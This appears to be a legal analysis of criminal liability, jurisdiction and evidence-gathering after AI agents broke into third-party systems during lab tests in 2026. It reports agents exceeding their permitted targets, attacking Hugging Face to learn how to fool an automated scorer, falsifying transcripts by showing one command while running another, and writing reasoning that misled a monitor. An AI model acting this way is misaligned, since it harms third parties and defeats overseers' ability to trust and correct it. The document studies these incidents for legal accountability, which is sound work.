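Fear of blame affects both companies and governments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories to the EU's Code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the chapter does not stop a regulator from opening an investigation because of what a report contains. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before they published, and they are the two companies now facing possible formal probes. Google did not disclose its three break-ins until a newspaper asked. A cautious lawyer at another lab could conclude from this that it is safer not to report.

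Aviation separates the inquiry into causes from the question of who pays. Investigators examine accidents and serious near misses to prevent the next one, not to assign blame. Küsters notes that these investigations cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, and asks whether the AI Office could do something comparable. That would be difficult for the office in its present form, because the people who received a lab's candid account could also fine the lab. A separate investigator would be better, and would need the power to examine the logs.

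Keeping quiet is also risky for A's government. If B later proved that A knew about the agent and gave no warning, A would be in a much worse position than if it had warned B. Albania was in that position after it failed to warn ships about mines in the Corfu Channel. A's lawyers might still prefer not to put a warning in writing, because it would show that A knew about the agent.

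## Whether a crime was committed and which courts may try it

A lab's report to a regulator may also be the first evidence that a prosecutor sees. Police in State B usually need a suspected offence before they can search premises, arrest people or ask another country for evidence. The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, officially the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). It obliges each party to make certain acts crimes under its own law, so B's prosecutors would charge a suspect under B's criminal code.

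### Three offences and two conditions

| Offence | The act | What a state may also require |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access (Article 2) | Entering all or part of a computer system | A breach of security measures, a dishonest intent such as obtaining data, or a connection to another computer |
| Data interference (Article 4) | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Serious harm |
| System interference (Article 5) | Seriously hindering a system's functioning by means of data | Its own threshold for "serious", such as a minimum loss |

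A person who did what the agent did to the power distributor would probably have committed all three offences. The other incidents of 2026 also match offences on the list. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, which is data interference. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the official commentary on the convention, also classifies planting malicious code as data interference, which covers the package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI.

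All three offences have two further conditions: the act must be "without right", and someone must have committed it intentionally.

"Without right" is the easier condition for B to prove. It mainly means without authority from the law, a contract or the owner's consent. An owner may let others attack its system as a security test, so a lab can authorise an attack on its own sandbox but not on a power distributor in another country. Running a public website implies consent to visits, including by bots, so submitting a false tip through a public police form was probably not illegal access, though it might have been another offence. The agent in Australia's Medicare portal went further and took non-public files.

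The commentary also allows for acts done under lawful government authority. State A could exempt its AI safety agency under A's law, but State B would have no duty to honour the exemption if the agency's agent entered a computer in B.

Intent is where most of these cases run into trouble.

### Why an accident may be no offence

A defence lawyer for the lab's staff would argue roughly as follows:

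1. Each offence requires a person who acted intentionally.
2. A model is not a person in law.
3. No person at the lab intended the agent to enter the distributor's system.
4. Therefore nobody committed the offence.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the Budapest Convention counts a computer program as a kind of computer data and no court could usefully fine or imprison a model. The premise matters because some of the models left evidence that would be damning if a human had written it. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. But a model's reasoning doesn't show what an employee intended, especially if the employee had not read it.

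*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that the US Congress may need to act. An earlier Just Security article observed that criminal law traditionally holds a technology's operator responsible, and that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor.

That leaves the third premise. B's prosecutors would have to find the intent in something that people at the lab did or knew.

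### Looking for intent at the lab

The lab's staff did intend an attack when they gave a model hacking tools, switched off its safeguards and told it to break into something, but attacking your own practice target is lawful. They therefore had no criminal intent to transfer under the English doctrine of transferred malice, by which a person who aims a blow at one victim and hits another is as guilty as if they had hit the intended victim. The argument for criminal intent is strongest in Anthropic's case involving Opus 4.7, because the model's instructions named a company and a real company had that name. Even there, the evidence so far suggests that the people running the test believed the company was fictional. The argument fails completely for the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had asked that agent to do research.

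A prosecutor could argue instead that staff knew an escape was likely. The Budapest Convention does not define "intentionally". Its drafters left the exact meaning to each country, and countries differ a good deal on when foreseeing a result without wanting it counts as intent. In England, a jury may infer intent from foresight only if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. German law generally recognises *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, where a person seriously considers a result possible and accepts it. Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague that the agent will probably get out and break into someone's servers, but they should run the test anyway. A German court might treat that as intent, while an English court would probably call it recklessness.

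No such message has come to light in the 2026 cases. OpenAI had warning signs from May onwards, including agents that reached the internet. But a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person expected, and the company's records as a whole don't prove that. The staff who let ExploitGym continue on June 27 seem to have thought the activity was harmless. That could be even serious carelessness and still fall well short of accepting a break-in at Hugging Face.

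Under American law, a defendant is wilfully blind if they believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, a test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech* in 2011. Reviewing only a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic did for most evaluations, falls far short of that test. A manager who suspected break-ins and ordered staff not to open the logs would come much closer to meeting it. Even then, a prosecutor may still have to prove intent, because wilful blindness normally substitutes only for knowledge.

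The strongest reply applies to variant 1, in which B warns the lab while the agent is still active and the lab does nothing. A useful English precedent is *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then did nothing once he knew about it. German law also recognises a duty to act that arises from creating a danger.

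An employee who knows that the agent is inside a power distributor, has the power to stop it and leaves it running is in much the same position as Miller. From that moment, a person knows about the access and that it is unauthorised. The case would still require that the employee had received a clear warning and had some time to check it. On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from an alert to its first shutdowns, which looks like slow investigation rather than consent. The argument also does not help B if the agent had already finished before the warning arrived.

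### Where recklessness is enough

The Budapest Convention sets a minimum, so countries may punish more than it requires. Several of them accept recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) for part of the offence:

- *United Kingdom.* Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to do an unauthorised act while reckless about whether it will impair a computer. A graver offence covers serious damage, including disruption of energy supplies in any country, and again recklessness about the damage is enough. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised.
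- *Australia.* The federal Criminal Code punishes a person who modifies data while reckless about the impairment this may cause. That person too must know that the modification is unauthorised.
- *United States.* The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.

In all three countries, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the unauthorised act must be knowing or intentional. Lab staff who were only reckless about whether an agent would escape would normally have a defence, because they lacked that knowledge or intent.

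Robert Morris did not mean his 1988 worm to crash anything, and he argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In 1991 the appeals court held that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. Morris met that test because he had written the worm to get into other people's computers. The labs' staff in 2026, by contrast, could argue that they had meant their agents to stay out of other people's computers.

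B's parliament could close this gap by making it a crime to recklessly run an AI agent that enters someone else's system. Such a law would be consistent with the convention, but it could not apply to an outage that had already happened, and it would be of limited use against people in A unless A passed a similar law.

Prosecutors should also look beyond computer crime. Most countries punish negligent killing, and many punish negligently causing injury. If the blackout stopped a home ventilator and the patient died, B would need to show that a particular person was negligent and that this caused the death, but not that anyone intended the agent to enter the control system. Proving negligence and causation is difficult, as it is in any industrial accident.

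### The American case on AI and "access"

The first important American appeal about AI agents and hacking law concerned online shopping, and intent was not at issue. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon sued because the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts, at the customers' direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred the practice, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission made no difference.

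On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out that order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), no appeals court had decided whether an agent that helps a user navigate a website is itself engaged in unauthorised "access". The Ninth Circuit held that, on these facts, the user, not the tool, accesses the site. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the same reasoning covered California's computer crime law. McCarthy (2026), who had called the lower court's decision "shockingly poor", approved of the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

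According to the law firm ZwillGen, the ruling left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a computer. Perplexity's Assistant sends screenshots to the company's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had chosen their own target. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, and the appeal came early in the case, before any trial.

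The ruling might even help a prosecutor a little. In a lab's own test, there is no separate customer. The lab's staff set the task and its servers run the model, so if whoever directs the agent is treated as having accessed the system, that can only be the lab. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent. *When AI goes rogue*, an August news survey from Independent Tribune, reports several law firms' view that no court has considered how to determine intent when a program, rather than a person, causes an intrusion.

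The same survey discusses lawsuits and possible action by regulators but mentions no criminal charge over the break-ins. Hugging Face reported the case to law enforcement, and the FBI has declined to comment, so an investigation could be under way without the public knowing. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. He also said he would not pursue legal action for now, though his decision does not bind American prosecutors.

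### The lab as a defendant

If no single employee is guilty, B might prefer to charge the company. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires parties to make a company liable when someone in a leading position there commits a computer crime for its benefit. They must also make it liable when a lack of supervision or control by such a leader lets someone acting under the company's authority commit the crime for its benefit.

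The second situation in Article 12 applies only if a "natural person", meaning a human being, committed the offence while acting under the company's authority. A badly supervised AI test resembles this situation, but if nobody intended the agent's action, nobody committed a crime, and the leader's failure to supervise is not enough by itself. B could count the agent as the subordinate only by treating software as a human being.

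The benefit requirement is less of a problem. A court could reasonably find that a lab benefits because it gains from testing its models, or that it doesn't because it gains nothing from a model that cheats on the test.

National law can be broader here too. In Australia, prosecutors can prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, without identifying a guilty director. This would help them prosecute a lab whose managers routinely ignored escapes. But an employee, agent or officer of the company must still have performed the physical act. "Agent", in its traditional legal sense, means someone who acts on another's behalf, and a court would be unlikely to extend the term to an AI agent.

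Article 12 also allows a country to make the company's liability civil or administrative instead of criminal. An administrative fine for poor containment may suit an accident better than a prosecution, provided that B's law allows such a fine and B can collect it.

### The criminal customer

Variant 3, in which a criminal customer of the lab directed the agent at the distributor, is legally simpler. The customer intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The model was the customer's tool, and it makes no difference that the model worked out most of the steps. In the 2025 espionage campaign, which was of this kind, people picked the targets and Claude did most of the work.

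B should still choose the charge carefully because, according to the commentary, system interference requires an intent to seriously hinder the system. If the customer only wanted to steal billing records and the agent crashed the control system while doing so, the customer is guilty of illegal access but perhaps not of system interference, unless recklessness about the damage is enough under B's law. The blackout might then have more effect on the customer's sentence than on the verdict.

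The lab is unlikely to be an accomplice. Under Article 11, aiding a computer crime requires an intent that the crime be committed, and a company that sold an ordinary subscription had no such intent. Article 6 covers people who supply hacking tools, but only if the tools are designed or adapted primarily for committing these offences and the supplier intends that use. After long debate, the drafters decided not to include all dual-use tools, and a general-purpose model is clearly dual-use. Article 6 could apply, however, to a version that someone had stripped of its safeguards and sold to people who break into computer systems. It could help B in variant 4, where a stranger runs a downloaded model.

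If that stranger merely lost control of the agent, B faces the same problem of intent as with the lab.

### The UN convention

A second global treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is moving slowly toward taking effect. It opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth country joins, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures and three ratifications on December 4. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China and Russia signed on the first day, and Germany, Canada and India signed during 2026. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, has not signed.

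The new treaty would not solve B's problem even if everyone joined. The text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) repeats the three Budapest offences almost word for word, including "intentionally" and "without right". The main change on intent makes illegal access slightly easier to narrow, since a state may now require a "dishonest or criminal intent" where the Budapest text has only "dishonest". Azerbaijan has already used this option and will punish illegal access only if someone breached security measures to obtain data or with another dishonest or criminal purpose. A lab's engineers would be even harder to convict of illegal access there than under the basic rule.

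CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reports that, during the negotiations, the chair described the convention as a criminal justice instrument that prohibits certain behaviour by "physical persons". That description leaves out both AI models and governments.

Some governments already want to add a protocol with further offences, and a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe the proposals in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia wants the protocol to cover the criminal use of AI, terrorism, extremism and, as a catch-all, other intentional acts that cause substantial harm. China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. It also proposes possible liability for firms that provide advertising, payments or technical support and "should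 have known" that criminals were using their services. That last proposal requires much less than intent and, depending on the drafting, might cover a lab in variant 3, but it would not cover an accident with no criminal behind it.

The EU, Norway, New Zealand and the UK are all wary of new offences. The UK would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a gap. Anjum and Abdalla note that the existing offences are technologically neutral and already cover conduct involving AI if their elements are met, which is a good reason to doubt the need for an offence of hacking with AI. But if an AI agent hacks without anyone intending it, an essential element is missing. An offence of recklessly losing control of an agent would pass the UK's test more easily than most of what Russia and China have proposed.

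### Which countries may prosecute

If an offence was committed, either because a customer ordered the attack or because the lab ignored a warning, three countries could claim jurisdiction.

Article 22 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. A computer crime can take place in more than one territory. B can claim jurisdiction because the damaged computer is in B, even though the suspect was never there. A can claim jurisdiction because people in A started the agent or failed to stop it. C can also claim jurisdiction if the agent broke into the rented server there.

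States have long claimed jurisdiction over acts abroad that cause harm on their territory or ships, even when the harm was unintended. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch for involuntary manslaughter. France objected that he had acted on a French ship, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice found that no rule prevented Turkey from trying him, because his negligence had taken effect on the Turkish ship. States later changed the rule for collisions at sea by treaty, but the broader principle survived. If B charged someone in A with negligently causing a death during the blackout, B could reasonably cite the *Lotus* case as precedent.

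Under Article 22, a state should also have jurisdiction over its nationals who commit these offences abroad, if the act is also a crime where they did it. State D could therefore prosecute one of its nationals who works at the lab in A. States may opt out of this rule, but not the territorial one, and they may keep any wider jurisdiction that their own law provides.

When several parties claim jurisdiction over the same case, Article 22 requires them to consult "where appropriate" about who should prosecute. It does not rank their claims or oblige B to drop its case because A has opened one. A would usually be the practical choice, since the suspects, the logs and most of the witnesses are there. But the victims are in B, which may doubt that A's prosecutors will be eager to prosecute one of A's most valuable companies.

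### A charge without an arrest

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to *prescribe*, the power to apply a country's law to certain conduct, from jurisdiction to *enforce*, the power to arrest, search and punish. B can usually apply its law to the outage, but it can enforce that law only inside B. The *Lotus* judgment gave states wide freedom to prescribe but held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. Article 5 of the UN convention preserves the same limit.

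B can therefore investigate, charge a suspect and issue an arrest warrant, but it needs A to hand the suspect over. Article 24 of the Budapest Convention covers extradition for the convention's offences if they are punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Parties with no extradition treaty between them can use the convention as the legal basis. Extradition should work reasonably well in variant 3 if the customer is in a country that has joined the convention. China has not joined, and its law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens, so a request for the operators behind the 2025 campaign would be unlikely to succeed if they are Chinese citizens living in China.

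Extradition can fail even when the countries are close allies and the offence is clear. The United States sought the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government agencies. In 2018 the High Court in London refused, partly because of his health and partly because it thought England was the better place for a trial.

Under Article 24, if A refuses to extradite a suspect solely because the suspect is its national, or because it considers that it has jurisdiction, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors if B asks, and tell B the outcome. Those prosecutors must treat the case like any comparable offence in A, and need not bring charges if the evidence is weak.

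The remedy does not help when the action was unintended. If A's law requires intent and nobody had it, A refuses extradition because there was no crime under its law, and it has no duty to consider a prosecution. Passing a tougher law would not help B secure extradition, because the conduct must be punishable in both countries. Under such a law, however, an engineer from the lab could still be arrested when visiting B, or a country with a similar law that extradites to B.

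The lab, as a company, cannot be extradited. Even if B's law allows B to convict and fine the lab, courts in A will generally not collect another country's criminal fine unless a treaty or statute requires them to. B could still collect from the lab's offices, bank accounts or customer payments in B, but the fine would have hardly any force against a lab that does no business there.

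## Getting evidence from a foreign lab

The lab in State A holds almost all the evidence that would show whether anyone committed a crime. State B can request this evidence in several ways, but the fast ones mostly don't cover it, because governments designed them for getting customers' data from email and cloud companies rather than a lab's record of its own test.

### What an investigator needs

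| Evidence | Who holds it | How soon it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | The distributor, the hosting company in C, the lab | Days to months, depending on each holder's settings |
| Transcript of the agent's actions and reasoning | The lab, sometimes its testing contractor | When the lab's storage period ends; parts may vanish during the run |
| The prompt and task files | The lab or contractor | When someone edits or replaces them |
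| Sandbox settings | The lab or contractor | Hours, once engineers start rebuilding |
| The exact model version | The lab | When the lab deletes or retrains it |
| Access to rerun that version | The lab | When the lab shuts it down |
| Staff messages and records of alerts | The lab | Weeks, if messages delete themselves |

Staff messages are on the list because the transcript records what the model did but not what any person expected. A prosecutor who has to prove intent may need these messages most.

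Repair work can destroy evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5, it kept the server's storage. On July 19 and 20 it wiped and reinstalled machines that agents had taken over, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Agents had also left files in an outside storage account, and OpenAI arranged to copy these before removing them. The copies contained the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations. If staff had deleted the files without copying them, the companies might have lost that link.

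Restricting access to a model preserves it but can keep investigators from using it. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack, moved the saved versions into restricted storage, and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. Outside reviewers who came to study the incident could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

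### Eight routes, and how far each one reaches

| Route | Does it reach the lab's own test records? | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request (Budapest Convention, Articles 29–30) | Yes, but only to freeze them | Hours to days |
| 24/7 contact network (Article 35) | It carries other requests | Hours |
| Mutual legal assistance (Articles 25 and 31) | Yes | 6 to 24 months |
| Consent (Article 32) | Yes, if the lab agrees | Up to the lab |
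| Second Additional Protocol | Mostly no | Not yet in force |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Yes, through mutual assistance | Not yet in force |
| US CLOUD Act agreements | No | Days to weeks |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Probably not | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

B should start with a preservation request under Article 29 of the Budapest Convention, in which it names the offence it is investigating, summarises the facts, describes the data and says that it will send a full request later. A then has the lab keep the data for at least 60 days, and for longer if the full request arrives in time. B can't read the data yet, which makes it easier for A to agree. The article covers stored data of any kind, including test transcripts and customers' emails.

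On the first day, B can send such a request only to C. But if C finds that a service provider in another country carried the traffic, Article 30 requires C to quickly give B enough data to identify that provider and the path the traffic took.

These requests can go through the contact points that Article 35 requires every party to keep available around the clock. Papua New Guinea's accession in May brought the convention to 82 parties, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States has been a party since 2007.

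B normally needs mutual legal assistance to read the records. Its prosecutors write to a central authority in A, usually the justice ministry, which checks the request and passes it to someone who can order the lab to hand over the data. Article 31 applies to data on any computer in A, whoever owns it, so it is the only compulsory route now in force between the convention's parties that clearly covers a lab's test records.

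It is also slow. In 2014 the committee of the convention's parties found that answers normally took six to 24 months. A 2013 review for President Obama put the average for requests to the United States at about ten months. Article 31 calls for a faster answer when data is especially likely to disappear, but B can hardly argue that the data is at risk once A has preserved it. A can also refuse if disclosure would harm its security or other essential interests, and it probably will if the lab was working for A's defence ministry.

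The lab's test records are usually easier for B to obtain than a suspect's emails would be. American law generally requires a warrant, based on probable cause, for the content of customers' messages. A company's records of its own tests are ordinary business records, and an American court can usually order the company to produce them on a lower standard. If A's police already have the records from their own inquiry, they can send B copies under Article 26 without waiting for a request.

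### Asking the lab directly

Article 32 lets B's police receive data stored in A without going through A's government if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. A lab has that authority over most of its own test records, more clearly than an email company does over its customers' emails. The article also covers public data, so B's police could download a transcript that a lab had published.

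Police have long asked companies for evidence directly. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes how this informal, voluntary cooperation grew up alongside mutual legal assistance. It may be the fastest way to get a transcript, but the lab chooses what to send. A lab that fears prosecution may send the agent's logs and withhold its employees' messages.

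### The newer treaties and laws

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol is meant to shorten the wait for foreign evidence, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories, including the United States, and only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica on April 15, 2026.

Its main tools would let B order a service provider in A to disclose who is behind an account, and would require A to enforce B's orders for account details and traffic data within weeks. The convention defines a service provider as a body that lets its users communicate by computer, or that handles data for such a service or its users. A lab that sells a chatbot may fit that definition when it serves customers. But when the lab tests its own model, no customer is involved, and a transcript of the test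 is neither account details nor traffic data.

Two parts of the protocol would help more. Prosecutors from A and B could form a joint team and share evidence without a new request each time. B could also ask for emergency mutual assistance, which isn't limited to service providers, but only while someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk. A blackout affecting hospitals would meet that test until the power came back.

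The UN Convention against Cybercrime follows the Budapest rules on preservation, contact points and mutual assistance fairly closely, but has no equivalent of access by consent. For crimes it doesn't list, it covers electronic evidence only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Once in force, it could help B get evidence from countries outside the Budapest Convention.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that American communications and cloud companies must give American investigators the data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to those companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

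Australia's agreement would not have helped it investigate the Medicare breach. Orders under these agreements cover only data that a company holds as a provider of services to the public. The Act also forbids foreign governments from targeting a "United States person", which includes a company incorporated in the United States. Australia might use its agreement to identify a foreign criminal who had misused ChatGPT, but not to obtain OpenAI's record of what OpenAI's own agent did.

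The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, looks more promising. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send an order straight to a company's representative in another. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* reports that companies that ignore an order risk fines of up to 2 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, and that every member state except Denmark takes part. Preservation orders last 60 days and can run to 90, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026). The rules apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer covered services there, as the Government of Ireland explains, regardless of where the data is.

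If B were a member state, it could therefore serve an order on an American lab's representative in, say, Dublin. A threat to critical infrastructure that puts lives in danger would count as an emergency. But the regulation covers only data connected with services that a company offers in the EU. The law firm Heuking (2026) writes that whether a company is covered depends on the design of the service rather than its formal classification. An internal test is not a service to anyone. B could point out that the regulation defines "content data" very broadly, but a court would probably still ask which service the transcript came from.

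Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that orders cover only data that already exists when they arrive, so B couldn't use one to make a lab record an agent that is still running. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* reports that many of the national laws and authorities the system depends on were not ready shortly before it started.

The fast routes would work much better if a criminal customer had directed the agent, because the lab would then hold that customer's account details, payment records and prompts, which is the kind of data these laws were written for. The fast routes also suit requests to the hosting company in C. For an accident at the lab, B's best plan is to have the records preserved at once, ask the lab for a voluntary copy, and send a mutual assistance request in case the lab refuses.

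### If it was an accident, is there still a criminal case?

All these routes except asking the lab serve criminal investigations. The convention's computer crimes require intent, so if the harm was accidental, A's justice ministry could reply that there is no crime to help investigate. Many countries also will not search premises or compel disclosure for another state unless the conduct would be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality.

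B can answer that suspicion is enough to start. Police investigate to find out whether someone committed an offence, and here the evidence of intent is inside the lab. If A could refuse because B had not yet proved intent, no state could investigate a computer crime that began abroad. The convention supports B on preservation, since A may not insist on dual criminality before freezing data for offences the convention defines. On disclosure, Article 25 requires A to consider the underlying conduct, not what each country calls the offence. It is a crime almost everywhere for a person to intentionally break into a power company and disable its controls.

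That answer is strong in the first weeks but weakens once the lab has published a credible account of an accident, because A can then reasonably ask B what points to a particular person. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could have cited the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. Without something that specific, A may close the file, and B's own prosecutors may have to do the same because they can't keep a criminal case open just to collect evidence for the foreign ministry. A may also hand over records on condition that B uses them only for the investigation named in its request, so the distributor's lawyers might never see a transcript that B's police already have.

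Other ways to get evidence do not depend on intent. If someone died in the blackout, B can investigate negligent killing, and mutual assistance under the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime. Regulators can demand documents under their own powers. The distributor may also be able to use an American statute, Section 1782, which lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a proceeding abroad. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the foreign proceeding need only be within reasonable contemplation. The distributor does not have to allege a crime, but the judge may refuse and the process can take months.

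### What outsiders saw in 2026

*Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* (Bada, 2026) reported that in July Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, demanded that OpenAI publish the complete traces of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI published a narrative with a timeline. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's account left out the prompt and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's own account of July 29 included code and evidence from its systems.

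OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days on its premises. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had built. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and they took no payment for the investigation.

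With their access, the reviewers found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and notice the cheating. People had generally thought the agents wanted the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown the motive so clearly.

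For a prosecutor, though, the review has a large gap, because the reviewers were not asked what employees knew and when, and any criminal intent would have to be found there. The review also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but those conclusions are about what the agents did and why.

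A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted companies to give reviewers the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, with a law to compel it after serious incidents. That seems fair, because reviewers who depend on an invitation can look only where the company lets them.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for a METR review of its four incidents. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The company has also published one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It withheld the others in July to protect the organisations affected.

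### Can an investigator trust a transcript?

Investigators can't rely on a transcript from a foreign lab without checking it against other evidence. AI agents at OpenAI found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they studied. The examples were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but a false entry would also mislead police.

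Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, partly because containers had reset during the run. They gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the sequence. B would need exact times to match an agent's command to the moment the control system failed. It should compare the transcript with the distributor's logs and the hosting company's records, giving most weight to records from machines that the agent never controlled.

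The volume of evidence is another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the reviewers used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free, to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. The reviewers caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them. A court would want a human expert to have read every passage the case relied on, and B would probably want a different company's model to do the searching.

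A transcript can also mislead investigators if the model's explanations are persuasive. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the PyPI transcript, the system flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to pass actions it otherwise flagged. Investigators would do well to read the actions before the explanations.

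### What a rerun can prove

A rerun can start partway through the original transcript, to see what the model does next, or rebuild the whole scenario, and Anthropic did both.

Researchers replayed the point where the internal research model had identified a real company and stopped. Given up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays. It stopped every time when they added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a made-up one.

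For the PyPI case, Anthropic built a simulated scenario in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

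If a lab has withdrawn the model that caused the outage and offers B its current model instead, tests on the current model may make the accident look much less likely than it was.

A rerun can suggest what the lab might have learned if it had run a similar test beforehand, which is more relevant to carelessness than to intent. It cannot show what happened on the day, or directly show what an employee knew. An 82 percent rate measured in September doesn't prove that anyone expected the behaviour in April.

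Reruns are most useful for judging precautions. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. When researchers added a notice to the system's output saying access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. B could argue from this that one clear sentence might have prevented the break-in, since Anthropic admits its prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

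The lab could respond that a sentence in the opening prompt might have had little effect by the end of these runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, it stopped 90 percent of the time, but only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier. A court would need an expert who could test both arguments on the original model.

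If the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, B can do the reruns itself, but B would lack the transcript, which is on an unknown person's computer.

### Secrets, security and lawyers

Labs have good reasons to withhold some of this. Prompts, tools and training methods can be trade secrets, and OpenAI gave that reason for removing some details of its research model's training and use from the METR and Redwood review. But B can find out what a model did to a power distributor without knowing how the lab trained it. If B does need sensitive material, its expert can examine it on the lab's premises. American courts already do something similar in software disputes, letting the other side's experts read source code on a locked-down computer.

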